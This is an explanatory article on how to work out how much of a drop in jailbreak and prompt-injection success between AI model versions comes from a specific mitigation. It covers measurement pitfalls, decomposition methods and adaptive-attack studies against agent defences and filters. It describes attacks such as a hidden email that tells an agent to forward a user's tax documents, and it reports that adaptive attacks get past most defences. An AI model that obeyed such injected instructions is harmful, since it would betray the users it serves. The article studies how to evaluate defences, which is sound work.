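# How much of a fall in attack success between AI model versions is due to the mitigation?

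## What a fall in attack success can mean

Attack success rate is the usual measure of how well an AI system resists people who try to make it misbehave. It is the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves within a stated number of attempts. Developers and outside evaluators measure it by attacking a model, and they do so again when a new version appears. The rate has often fallen, and the developer credits a safety measure it added between the two versions.

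OpenAI made a claim of this kind in July 2026 about a new release, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had trained using attacks from GPT-Red, a model trained to attack its other models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, "as a result", the new release had a sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier, on OpenAI's hardest benchmark for one type of attack. The training may account for all of this fall or only half of it, because a developer can change a great deal in four months. A success rate can also drop without any change in the model's real resistance, because the attacks are out of date or the scoring has shifted.

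### The parts of a safety test

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text, called the prompt. A version is one release of such a model, or of a system built on it, including its filters and settings. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released a single model in September 2026 in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An attacker may fare quite differently against the two forms, so they count as two versions. A developer who rewrites the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) or changes the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) has also made a new version for the purposes of a test, even if nobody announces one.

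A mitigation is a specific change that a developer makes to lower attack success. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists many kinds. Some change the model itself, such as extra safety training, or adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Others work outside the model, such as separate classifiers that read the input or output and cut off harmful exchanges, monitoring that can lead to bans, and limits on the number of queries. Developers may release several mitigations together. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update for a web-browsing assistant that combined a newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it. If attacks succeeded less often after that update, the drop alone would not show which of the two changes caused it.

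A goal is one harmful request or action that the attacker wants from the model, such as a guide to building a phishing website. The model may refuse a plain request, so attackers reword or disguise it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls the plain request a seed prompt and the disguised version an attack prompt, and one goal can have many attack prompts. The paper also distinguishes the hazard, which is the kind of harm at stake, from the attack, which is the trick that produces it and can work for many harms.

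NIST uses the word "jailbreak" for an attack in which the user tries to get around the restrictions on a model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the user is innocent and often the victim. OpenAI gives the hypothetical case of an email that instructs an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write, to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. The user asks the agent to summarize unread mail, and the attack succeeds if the agent opens the email and follows the hidden instructions.

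A judge then decides whether an answer or action counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. One such rule searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and records a success when it finds none. However, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that an answer without a refusal phrase may still not address the request or contain anything useful to an attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which the paper likens to an expert's ruling on whether the answer broke the stated policy. Evaluators want to know how the expert would rule, but they usually have only the judge's decision.

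### From answers to a rate

A test puts these parts together as follows. The evaluator draws up a list of n goals and sets an attempt budget, the number of tries (or the amount of search) that the attacker may spend on each goal. For every goal the attacker gets up to K answers out of the version under test, and the judge marks each answer as a success or a failure. Let Sᵢ be 1 if the judge marked at least one answer for goal i as a success, and 0 if it marked none. The attack success rate is then

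ASR(K) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading here, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because this is a share of goals, not of attacks. Not everyone uses the name this way. OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red's attacks are averages over individual attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that succeed, and separately reports the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. The two rates can differ greatly. In several of that report's test domains, attempts rarely succeeded, yet a persistent automated search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. For example, if 100 goals are attempted 50 times each, and 40 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 goals, the rate is 0.8% per attempt but 30% per goal.

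For a single goal there is a formula that links the two. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same chance p, and that the attempts are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues work through an example in which an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The increase comes entirely from the number of attempts, because the chance of success on each one stays the same.

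This has an awkward consequence for anyone who compares versions. Imagine that a mitigation really does halve the chance per attempt, from 2% to 1%, for every goal on the list. The formula then gives these rates:

| Attempts per goal | Old version (2% per attempt) | New version (1% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

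The improvement is the same in every row, but an evaluator who allows one attempt would report that the success rate halved, while one who allows 500 would report almost no change. An evaluator who gave the old version 100 attempts and the new one 10 would see a fall from 87% to 10%, most of which comes from the smaller budget. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this sort of mismatch to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They found such mismatches in published work on jailbreaks.

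The formula is only a guide. Attempts are not independent if an attacker learns from each refusal, and the chance of success may rise as the search goes on. Goals also differ in difficulty. If each of ten goals can be reached on 10% of attempts, an attacker should reach about 65% of them after ten attempts at each. If one goal can be reached on every attempt and the other nine never can, the average success rate per attempt is still 10%, but the attacker reaches only 10% of the goals however many attempts they make. The average per attempt is therefore not enough to work out the success rate for a large budget. Equal numbers of attempts can also involve different amounts of effort, because some attacks use a second model or heavy computation to prepare each prompt.

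A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as successes do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successes, and its mistakes are independent, a goal with 90 harmless answers has a 60% chance of being counted as reached.

### Why attacks and defences change together

Attacks on AI systems change because developers study the attacks and attackers study the defences. They therefore don't provide the fixed standard that most measurements use.

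OpenAI describes its defense of the Atlas browsing assistant as a loop. An automated attacker searches for prompt injections that work on the current model. When it finds a new class of them, OpenAI trains an updated model, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed, and releases it. The automated attacker then searches for injections that work on the updated model. Outside attackers also have reason to look for another method when one stops working, and OpenAI expects them to keep adapting. It compares prompt injection to online scams, which people manage for years but never fully solve.

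Published attacks are especially easy to repair in this way. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect word-for-word copies of public attack prompts to work less well, because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. The same idea often still works when an attacker rewords the prompt. Maple and colleagues similarly worry that developers can train on a benchmark's public test prompts and tune their models to its public judge, which would improve scores without making the models more robust.

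Lists of old attacks can also mislead when nobody has patched the new version against them, because people tend to save the prompts that worked. A list of prompts that beat the old version shows that version at its weakest, so a new version that is different but no more robust will probably do better on it. The list does not measure how often someone trying to break the new version would succeed. NIST notes more generally that an evaluation captures vulnerability at one moment, and that the assessment may change when new attacks appear.

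### Six explanations for the same fall

Suppose the attack success rate fell from 40% on the old version to 10% on the new one. At least six things could explain the fall, and each has an everyday counterpart.

- The mitigation: a shop fits a better lock, and burglars who used to get in now give up at the door.
- Other changes in the model: the shop has fewer thefts because it has stopped stocking anything worth stealing.
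- Stale attacks: the owner changes the lock, tries the old keys in it and concludes that nobody can get in.
- Judge drift, a change in the judge while the answers stay the same: a new examiner takes over and gives the same essay a lower mark.
- Differential judge error, where an unchanged judge makes mistakes at different rates on different versions' answers: one examiner marks everybody, but cannot read one pupil's handwriting.
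- Chance: a coin that lands heads seven times in ten throws may land heads four times in the next ten, and it is still the same coin.

Changes in the model that have nothing to do with safety can also lower attack success, and their effect is easy to underrate. Attackers will get less from a model that refuses more requests of every kind or has become worse at the task they want done. OpenAI does not count this as useful robustness, and Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". Attack success may also rise despite better safety training, because a more capable model may follow a disguised request that its predecessor could not interpret.

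Several of the six can operate at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Stale attacks might push the measured rate down by twenty points while a stricter definition of success, one that counts more answers as harmful, pushes it up by ten. A flat rate can therefore hide a real improvement. Stale attacks, the two judge problems and chance all concern the measurement. If an evaluator could remove them, by giving attackers equal effort against both versions and scoring both by the same standard, the remaining change in attack success would be the version effect, which comes from everything that differs between the two versions. The mitigation effect is the part of the version effect that would vanish if the developer removed only that mitigation, and a formal split of the fall must separate the two effects.

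### What "caused" means here

Claiming that a mitigation caused a fall in attack success means comparing the new version with a twin that has the same training data, settings and other safeguards, but not the mitigation. This twin may never have existed. The old version is not the twin, because it differs from the new version in many other ways.

Suppose again that attack success falls from 40% to 10%, this time with no problems in the attackers, the judge or the sample. If the twin would have scored 25%, the mitigation accounts for 15 of the 30 points and other changes in the model account for the rest. If the twin would have scored 10%, the mitigation had no effect. If the twin would have scored 45%, perhaps because the new model is more capable and so more useful to an attacker, the mitigation lowered attack success by 35 points, more than the whole fall. A before-and-after comparison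 yields 40% and 10% in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. Testing more goals would not help, because the missing information is the score of the twin, which nobody tested.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a drug, because patients often recover without treatment. They usually deal with it by giving the drug to some patients at random and comparing them with a control group that doesn't get it. In some ways, AI developers can make a better comparison, because they can copy a model exactly. If the mitigation is a separate filter, they can test the same system with the filter off. If it is a change in training, they need to train another version without the change, which can be expensive. Outside evaluators can rarely make either comparison.

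OpenAI considered whether GPT-5.6 Sol had become harder to attack merely by doing less. It tested general capabilities and needless refusals, found that normal capabilities were unaffected, and concluded that this was not the explanation. These results help rule out one alternative, but they don't show how much of the fall is due to the new training. Measuring that would require the failure rate of a GPT-5.6 Sol trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI's sixfold comparison is with an older model.

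## Splitting the fall into its causes

A published fall in attack success is the difference between two success rates. Splitting that fall into causes requires several more rates, including some from tests that nobody has run. Let R(v, a, j) be the expected attack success rate when attackers use attacks a on version v and judge j scores the answers. "Expected" means the average over endless repetitions of the same test. The goals and the attempt budget stay the same throughout.

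A(v) stands for the attacks that a given method, with a given budget, produces when attackers develop them against version v, and s stands for the true standard, which the judge only approximates. R(old, A(old), s) is then the true rate at which attacks developed against the old version succeed on it.

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity someone wants to know, and an estimate is the value they calculate for it from data. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates means comparing two estimands, with the measured rates as evidence about them. The claim that a new version is "harder to attack" doesn't specify the estimand. It could be about people who reuse old attacks or people who work out new ones, and the answers for these two groups can differ greatly.

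### Old attacks and new attackers

An evaluator who replays a frozen attack set on both versions is trying to estimate

R(old, A(old), s) − R(new, A(old), s)

This is the effect on frozen attacks. If attackers instead get an equal budget to work on each version, the target is

R(old, A(old), s) − R(new, A(new), s)

which is the version effect. The two expressions differ only in which attacks the new version faces.

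Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack "direct" if its makers built it on the system they meant to attack, and a "transfer" attack if they built it on some other system. A frozen set is a direct attack on the old version and a transfer attack on the new one. Replaying it therefore changes two things at once: the model, and how well the attackers know the model. Staleness is the gap that results:

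R(new, A(new), s) − R(new, A(old), s)

A fall in the success rate of frozen attacks can be a real improvement. Comparing versions on frozen attacks is the right way to measure the risk from someone who copies a prompt from a website and gives up when it fails, and a developer who has blocked the prompts in circulation has done something useful. But the result doesn't predict how often people who keep trying will succeed.

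### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer reports that attack success was 44% on the old version and 12% on the new one, a fall of 32 points, and credits a mitigation. The evaluator built the attacks against the old version and replayed them on the new one. Suppose that someone could also learn the true rates, including the rate for a twin of the new version that lacks only the mitigation:

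| Version | Attacks | Scored by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Built for the old version | The judge | 44% (reported) |
| Old | Built for the old version | The true standard | 40% |
| Twin without the mitigation | Adapted to the twin | The true standard | 36% |
| New | Adapted to the new version | The true standard | 30% |
| New | Built for the old version | The true standard | 16% |
| New | Built for the old version | The judge | 12% (reported) |

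The rows lead from one reported number to the other in five steps, and each step belongs to one cause:

| Cause | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | (44 − 40) + (16 − 12) | 8 |
| Staleness | 30 − 16 | 14 |
| Version effect: other changes | 40 − 36 | 4 |
| Version effect: mitigation | 36 − 30 | 6 |
| Total | 44 − 12 | 32 |

The mitigation helped, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the fall. The developer could have arrived at the 32-point figure honestly. The success rate of people who reuse the old attacks really did fall by 24 points. The judge was off by only 4 points on each version, but it counted too many successes on the old one and too few on the new one, so its errors added 8 points to the measured fall. Either judge drift or differential judge error could have caused these errors.

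If the twin had scored higher than the old version, the part due to other changes would be negative and the mitigation's share of the version effect would exceed 100%, so it's safer to state the parts in points than as percentages of the fall.

The notation also makes attacks and judges look more independent than they are. An automated attacker often needs its own judge to identify promising attempts during the search. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the search stops as soon as a judge marks an attempt as successful, that judge affects which answers a second judge will score. Rescoring old answers with a new judge is therefore not the same as rerunning the whole test with the new judge.

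### Two conditions for comparing rates

In the example, 22 of the 32 points come from how the evaluator ran the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates, and the example meets neither.

They call the first one conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands must be worth comparing. To check this, an evaluator has to write down what success means, which goals are of interest, and the conditions the attackers work under, including their resources and information. If the claim is about determined attackers, the frozen comparison fails this check, because attackers had access to the old version while they built their attacks but not to the new one. Better judges and more goals would not fix that. The paper's example is a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an established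 one 31%. The new attack got 392 answers per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established attack got a single answer. The two figures therefore can't establish the published conclusion that the new attack was more effective.

The other condition, measurement validity, is that the measured rates accurately reflect the estimands. A judge whose errors differ between versions violates this condition, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. A poor list of goals also violates it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that a model could answer many of them without breaking any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. On a list like this, a new version that had only become more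 reluctant to discuss politics would look more secure.

A comparison between two versions can fail either condition, and so mislead, even when both face the same prompts, budget and judge. A precise definition of success can also be a bad one. The paper's example is a rule that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a successful attack, which is easy to measure exactly but has nothing to do with safety.

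In the invented example, an evaluator who met both conditions, with attackers adapting to each version, would find a fall of 10 points, which is the version effect.

### Why the order matters

The split of those 10 points into 6 for the mitigation and 4 for the other changes depends on a choice. The calculation starts from the old version, makes the other changes (40% to 36%) and adds the mitigation last (36% to 30%). Suppose that the developer had instead added the mitigation to the old version and changed nothing else, and that attackers who adapted to this model would succeed 28% of the time. There are now four rates, all invented and all measured with adapted attacks:

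| | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other changes | 40% | 28% |
| With the other changes | 36% | 30% |

If the mitigation is added first, it lowers the rate by 12 points, and the other changes then raise it by 2. The total fall is still 10 points, but the mitigation's part has doubled, and the other changes now raise the rate instead of lowering it.

This could happen if the other changes made the model both more capable, which helps attackers, and quicker to refuse, which stops many of the attacks that the mitigation also stops. Without the mitigation, the extra refusals prevent more attacks than the extra capability enables, so attack success falls. When the mitigation is already in place, the extra refusals stop few additional attacks, and the gain in capability raises attack success. Whenever two changes overlap or reinforce each other, the credit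 each one gets depends on which came first.

A common solution is to average what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could be introduced. Here the mitigation gets (12 + 6) / 2 = 9 points and the other changes get (4 − 2) / 2 = 1. The parts always add up to the whole, and a factor that makes no difference in any order gets zero. The method comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who asked how the members of a team should divide what they earn together. Economists use it too. *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019), for instance, applies it to changes in the wage premium for skilled workers, because the results would otherwise depend on the order of the calculation.

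The 9-point average is a reasonable way to share out credit, but it is not the difference between any two models that anyone could build. A developer deciding whether to keep the mitigation in the new version needs to know how much higher attack success would be without it. That difference, 6 points, is the mitigation effect. A developer deciding whether to add the mitigation to the old version needs the 12-point figure instead.

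### Older methods from demography and economics

Demographers face a similar problem when they compare death rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits the difference between two such rates into a part due to composition (the mix of ages) and a part due to the specific rates (the death rate at each age).

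The formula carries over easily to attacks, with methods of attack in place of ages. Suppose that attackers in the invented example have two methods, and that the true rates of 40% and 30% arose like this:

| | Share of attacks on old version | Share of attacks on new version | Success on old version | Success on new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 80% | 10% | 42% | 12% |
| Method 2 | 20% | 90% | 32% | 32% |

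The new version resists method 1 much better and method 2 no better at all, so attackers have moved to method 2. Replaying the old mix on the new version gives the 16% from before. Kitagawa's formula for the fall is

Σ (average success of method k) × (old share − new share of method k) + Σ (average share of method k) × (old success − new success of method k)

where each average is over the two versions and Σ means adding up over the methods. The second sum, for the specific rates, comes to 13.5 points. The first, for composition, comes to −3.5, because the move to method 2 won back some of what the attackers had lost. The formula needs only shares and rates, so an outsider could apply it to a published table without seeing a single prompt.

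In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, in separate papers, did something similar for wage gaps using regression, which fits a line relating pay to characteristics such as schooling. For two groups H and K, with average outcomes Ȳ, average characteristics X̄, slopes β and intercepts α, the decomposition is

Ȳ_H − Ȳ_K = (X̄_H − X̄_K)·β_H + [X̄_K·(β_H − β_K) + (α_H − α_K)]

The first term is the "explained" part, which comes from differences in characteristics. The bracket is the "unexplained" part, which comes from differences in how characteristics translate into pay. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of this one, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical characteristics, such as attack success and attack method.

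The regression formula values the difference in characteristics at group H's slopes, which makes H the reference. Using K's slopes is just as legitimate and can give a different answer. In the two-method example, valuing the change of mix at the new version's success rates attributes −14 points of the fall to composition and 24 to the specific rates. Using the old version's rates gives 7 and 3. So the attackers' change of method either raised attack success by 14 points or lowered it by 7, depending on the reference. Kitagawa's −3.5 and the Shapley value are both the average of −14 and 7.

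This kind of reversal also happens with real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. With ordinary linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign with the reference group in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a more complex pretrained model, this happened in 76. Only 2 of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, so many could be noise. But the paper also shows in theory that large samples and a correct model don't remove the problem. In one subset of patients with a raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to this gap with women as the reference, but subtracted 0.7 with men as the reference,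 a figure too small to distinguish from zero.

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions, and they are wary of Shapley averaging because it can hide that the two answers have opposite signs. Their advice seems right for attack success too. A reader who sees only the average, −3.5, can't tell that the two answers were −14 and 7.

Another option is to report the joint effect separately. In the two-method example, the new success rates alone would lower attack success by 24 points and the new mix alone would lower it by 7, but together they lower it by only 10, so the interaction is −21. It is this large because attackers mostly abandoned the method that the developer had fixed. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such an effect to instant coffee, which takes both powder and water, so it makes no sense to credit the pleasure of drinking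 it to whichever was added last. Reporting the interaction separately avoids the choice of order, but it leaves a large number that can't be assigned to either factor.

A more basic problem remains whichever formula is used. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010) warn in *Decomposition Methods in Economics* that decompositions are a form of accounting and do not generally identify causes. In their example, if labor unions disappeared, non-union wages would change too, so today's non-union wages are a poor guide to what everyone would earn without unions. Similarly, attackers moved to method 2 because the new version blocks method 1, so the change in the mix of methods is a consequence of the new version, not a separate cause. The 10-point version effect already includes it.

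### When the model is one of the factors

Machine-learning researchers have adapted these ideas to explain why a model that works well in one place does worse in another. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, treat each part of the process that generates the data as a player in Shapley's game. They estimate how the model would perform if only some of the parts changed, then average each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could change. They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, moving it from hospitals in the American Midwest to hospitals in the South. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age.

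The method requires the user to know which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two different causal explanations produce exactly the same drop in performance, so you can't tell from the drop alone which is true.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare two populations with a third, made up of the kinds of cases common in both, so that neither has to be the reference. Their model, trained in West Virginia, predicted employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. They attribute about 6.3 points of the drop to a different relationship between people's characteristics and employment, and about 2.1 points to a different mix of people. The method requires some overlap between the two populations, so it could not compare two AI versions on a new type of attack that nobody tried on the old one.

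*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that first splits the drop into broad parts in a fixed order, then uses Shapley values to find which variables matter within them. The method doesn't need a full causal diagram, and it gives confidence intervals. Two of its applications show that drops of similar size can have different causes. The accuracy of a model that predicts hospital readmission fell from 70% to 53% on heart-failure patients, mainly because those patients had different diagnoses. The accuracy of a model that predicts public health insurance coverage fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relationship between people's characteristics, above all income, and their coverage differed between the two states.

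All three methods keep the model fixed and change the data. This lets the researchers estimate combinations they never observed by reweighting the data they have, for example by counting each older patient several times. When the model itself changes, reweighting the old version's answers can't produce the answers of a version that has every new feature except the mitigation. To get those answers, someone has to build that version and attack it.

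Zhang and colleagues also assume that the parts of the process change independently of one another. That may be reasonable for patients, whose age doesn't depend on a hospital's software, but attackers choose their methods in response to the model. Treating the version and the attacks as independent factors therefore produces combinations that are hard to interpret, such as the old version facing attacks suited to the new one.

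A full Shapley split over the mitigation, the other changes, the attacks and the judge would involve 24 orders and 16 combinations. Fortunately, the mitigation effect needs only two of the rates:

R(twin, A(twin), s) − R(new, A(new), s)

In the invented example, these are the 36% and the 30%. The developer's report contained neither of them.

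## Fixed attack sets compared with attackers who adapt

The worked example used a fictional figure of 14 points for staleness. To measure staleness, evaluators have to develop new attacks against the new version, but many instead replay the same prompts, or reuse the same published methods, on one model after another.

### The same attacks on newer models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, ran a large replay of this kind. They wrote 60 harmful requests and applied 11 published jailbreak methods to each, for a total of 660 attacks. They tried these on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series, and trained a small language model to judge whether each answer fully satisfied the original request. The attacks succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training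 has improved.

That may be right, but the design can't confirm it. Several of the 11 methods need a model to develop their prompts against, and the researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. Some of these methods are adaptive, with an attacking model that reads each refusal and rewrites its prompt. But a prompt developed this way against GPT-4o-mini stays fixed when it is used on a later model. The trend therefore shows that this particular collection of attacks works less well on newer models. It doesn't show how well the same 11 methods would work if they started again on each model. It also doesn't show whether newer models resist because of better safety training in general, because developers trained them on these well-known methods, or for some other reason.

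A low attack success rate on a weak model can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated attack prompts. The smaller models gave muddled or irrelevant answers, which the judge counted as failed attacks.

Comparing a success rate from an old paper with a newly measured one is even riskier. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published rates. One reason they suggest is that some of the attacks are several years old, and the models of that time may have been easier to attack. Huang and colleagues also found that some methods did much worse than their inventors had reported, but for a different reason. These methods rewrite the request so heavily that the model answers a different question, which a lenient judge may count as a success.

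### How a frozen set goes stale

The most direct cause is training on published attacks. Developers can do this unintentionally, since models also learn from web pages that discuss well-known attacks. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in tests of how well AI agents find security flaws, where later models may be trained on published solutions. They note that researchers kept using datasets of computer intrusions from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. They also suspect that a model can do better on a benchmark by learning its format, without having seen any of its questions. If so, keeping the prompts secret protects a benchmark only partially.

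Developers often train a filter on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks, so it is best at catching attacks that resemble the known ones. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested a filter that a company had trained to detect prompt injections. It caught 61% of the original attacks on one of their agents, but only 1% after they redesigned the attacks to get past it.

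The third cause, selection, needs no action by the developer. Suppose two versions are equally easy to attack: of 1,000 candidate prompts, 100 work on each version, but only 40 work on both. An evaluator who replays the 100 prompts that worked on the old version will see the success rate drop from 100% to 40% on the new one, although a fresh search would find 100 working prompts for either version. Starting with the prompts that work on the new version would instead make the old one look safer by the same 60 points.

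The weaknesses of two model versions sometimes overlap very little. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three of Anthropic's models using the same 7,826 harmful requests. Opus 4.8 was vulnerable to requests about ransomware, software exploits and election interference, which almost never worked on the newer Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's worst area was psychological manipulation, where attacks that rely on persuasion succeeded 45.6% of the time. Saved prompts that had worked on Opus 4.8 would therefore have tested Fable 5.1 heavily in areas where it was strong, and could easily have missed its worst weakness.

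Maple and colleagues choose the attack settings that succeed most often across the models they try, and they acknowledge that this could put those models at an unfair disadvantage. From version 1.1 of their benchmark on, they plan to exclude any model that helped to generate attacks or judge answers. A developer comparing its own old and new versions can't do this if it found the attacks by attacking the old version, because it would have to exclude one of the two models it wants to compare.

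### Attacks rebuilt for each defence

Researchers first ran into these problems with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A small, deliberate change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defences seemed to prevent this when their inventors tested them on existing attacks. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that such defences often failed against attacks designed to defeat them. Training on a fixed collection of altered pictures didn't help much either. The training that gave meaningful protection generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

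*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. Many test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on attacks, some filter its input or output, and some check for tampering using a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

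For each defence, the researchers picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attackers repeatedly propose a prompt, see how the defended system responds, score the result and try to improve on it. One variant retrains the attacking model on what worked. In another, a model keeps a pool of promising prompts and produces variations on them. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

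Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two defences that change the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of AI agents. The adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still failed in 71% of cases. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't just exploiting the scoring.

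Zhan and colleagues had run a similar test earlier in 2025 on eight defences for AI agents. They used 100 test cases. In half of them, hidden instructions told the agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and in the other half to steal data. An attack succeeded if the agent used the tools the attacker wanted, which leaves less room for dispute than judging whether text is harmful. For an agent built on a small model called Vicuna-7B, the original attacks worked 56% of the time without a defence and as little as 12% of the time with one. After the researchers adapted the attacks, they worked more than 50% of the time against every defence. The same was true for a second agent, built on Llama 3 8B, even though the original attacks had worked on it only 9% of the time without a defence.

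Zhan and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes close to measuring staleness itself. Their attacks add a computer-generated string of text to the malicious instruction. For two of the defences, they compared strings generated against the undefended agent with strings generated specifically to beat the defence:

| Defence | Agent | String built without the defence in mind | String built for the defence | Difference |
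|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for garbled text | Vicuna | 24% | 76% | 52 points |
| Filter for garbled text | Llama 3 | 22% | 61% | 39 points |
| Paraphrasing of outside text | Vicuna | 53% | 79% | 26 points |
| Paraphrasing of outside text | Llama 3 | 8% | 54% | 46 points |

These gaps are much larger than the 14 points in the invented example. The gap between two ordinary releases would probably be smaller, because both defences were designed specifically to stop this type of string, and the adapted attacks used different search procedures as well as different targets. Still, an evaluator who replayed only the old strings would have missed between a third and six-sevenths of the successes.

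Both studies give attackers generous conditions. Zhan and colleagues assumed full access to the agent's model and to the defence, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems, and tested each defence alone. Nasr and colleagues asked whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes, and warn that their figures for different defences aren't comparable.

### Why both versions need the same attackers

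To judge a defence, you need to know how often the same attackers would beat the system without it. A high success rate against the defended system isn't enough to show that the defence is useless. For example, the original attacks beat the undefended Llama 3 agent 9% of the time, while the adapted attacks beat the defended agents more than 50% of the time. Because the attacks were different, these figures don't show that defences make agents less safe.

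In a smaller experiment, Zhan and colleagues also attacked an undefended agent with the same general technique. The attack worked in 9 of 16 cases without a defence, in 7 when the prompt warned the agent about injected instructions, and in 5 when a language model screened the incoming text. Both defences may have helped a little, though 16 cases are too few to be sure.

Nasr and colleagues provide a larger set of matched comparisons. They ran their search on 80 test cases from AgentDojo, with and without various defences, with a limit of 800 queries per case. They also recorded how often AgentDojo's stock attack worked. The last column below covers only the cases where the search succeeded.

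| System | Stock attack | Adaptive search | Median queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (Llama 3.3 with extra safety training) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

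The first pair is close to a comparison between two versions of one model. The extra training seems to have cut the stock attack's success rate by six-sevenths, but it lowered the adaptive search's success rate by only 4 points. It did slow the search down. With a limit of 20 queries, the search would have succeeded at least half the time against the original model and less than half the time against the trained one. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how many queries attackers are willing to make.

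At least part of the gap between 5% and 96% comes from the search being a stronger attack than the stock one, rather than from staleness. The search raised the success rate on the original Llama model from 35% to 100%, so its extra strength could explain most of the jump on the trained model.

The PIGuard filter helped more. It stopped the stock attack entirely and lowered the search's success rate by 29 points. But the share of ordinary tasks the system could complete also fell, from 74% to 39%, so some of the protection may come from the system completing fewer tasks of any kind.

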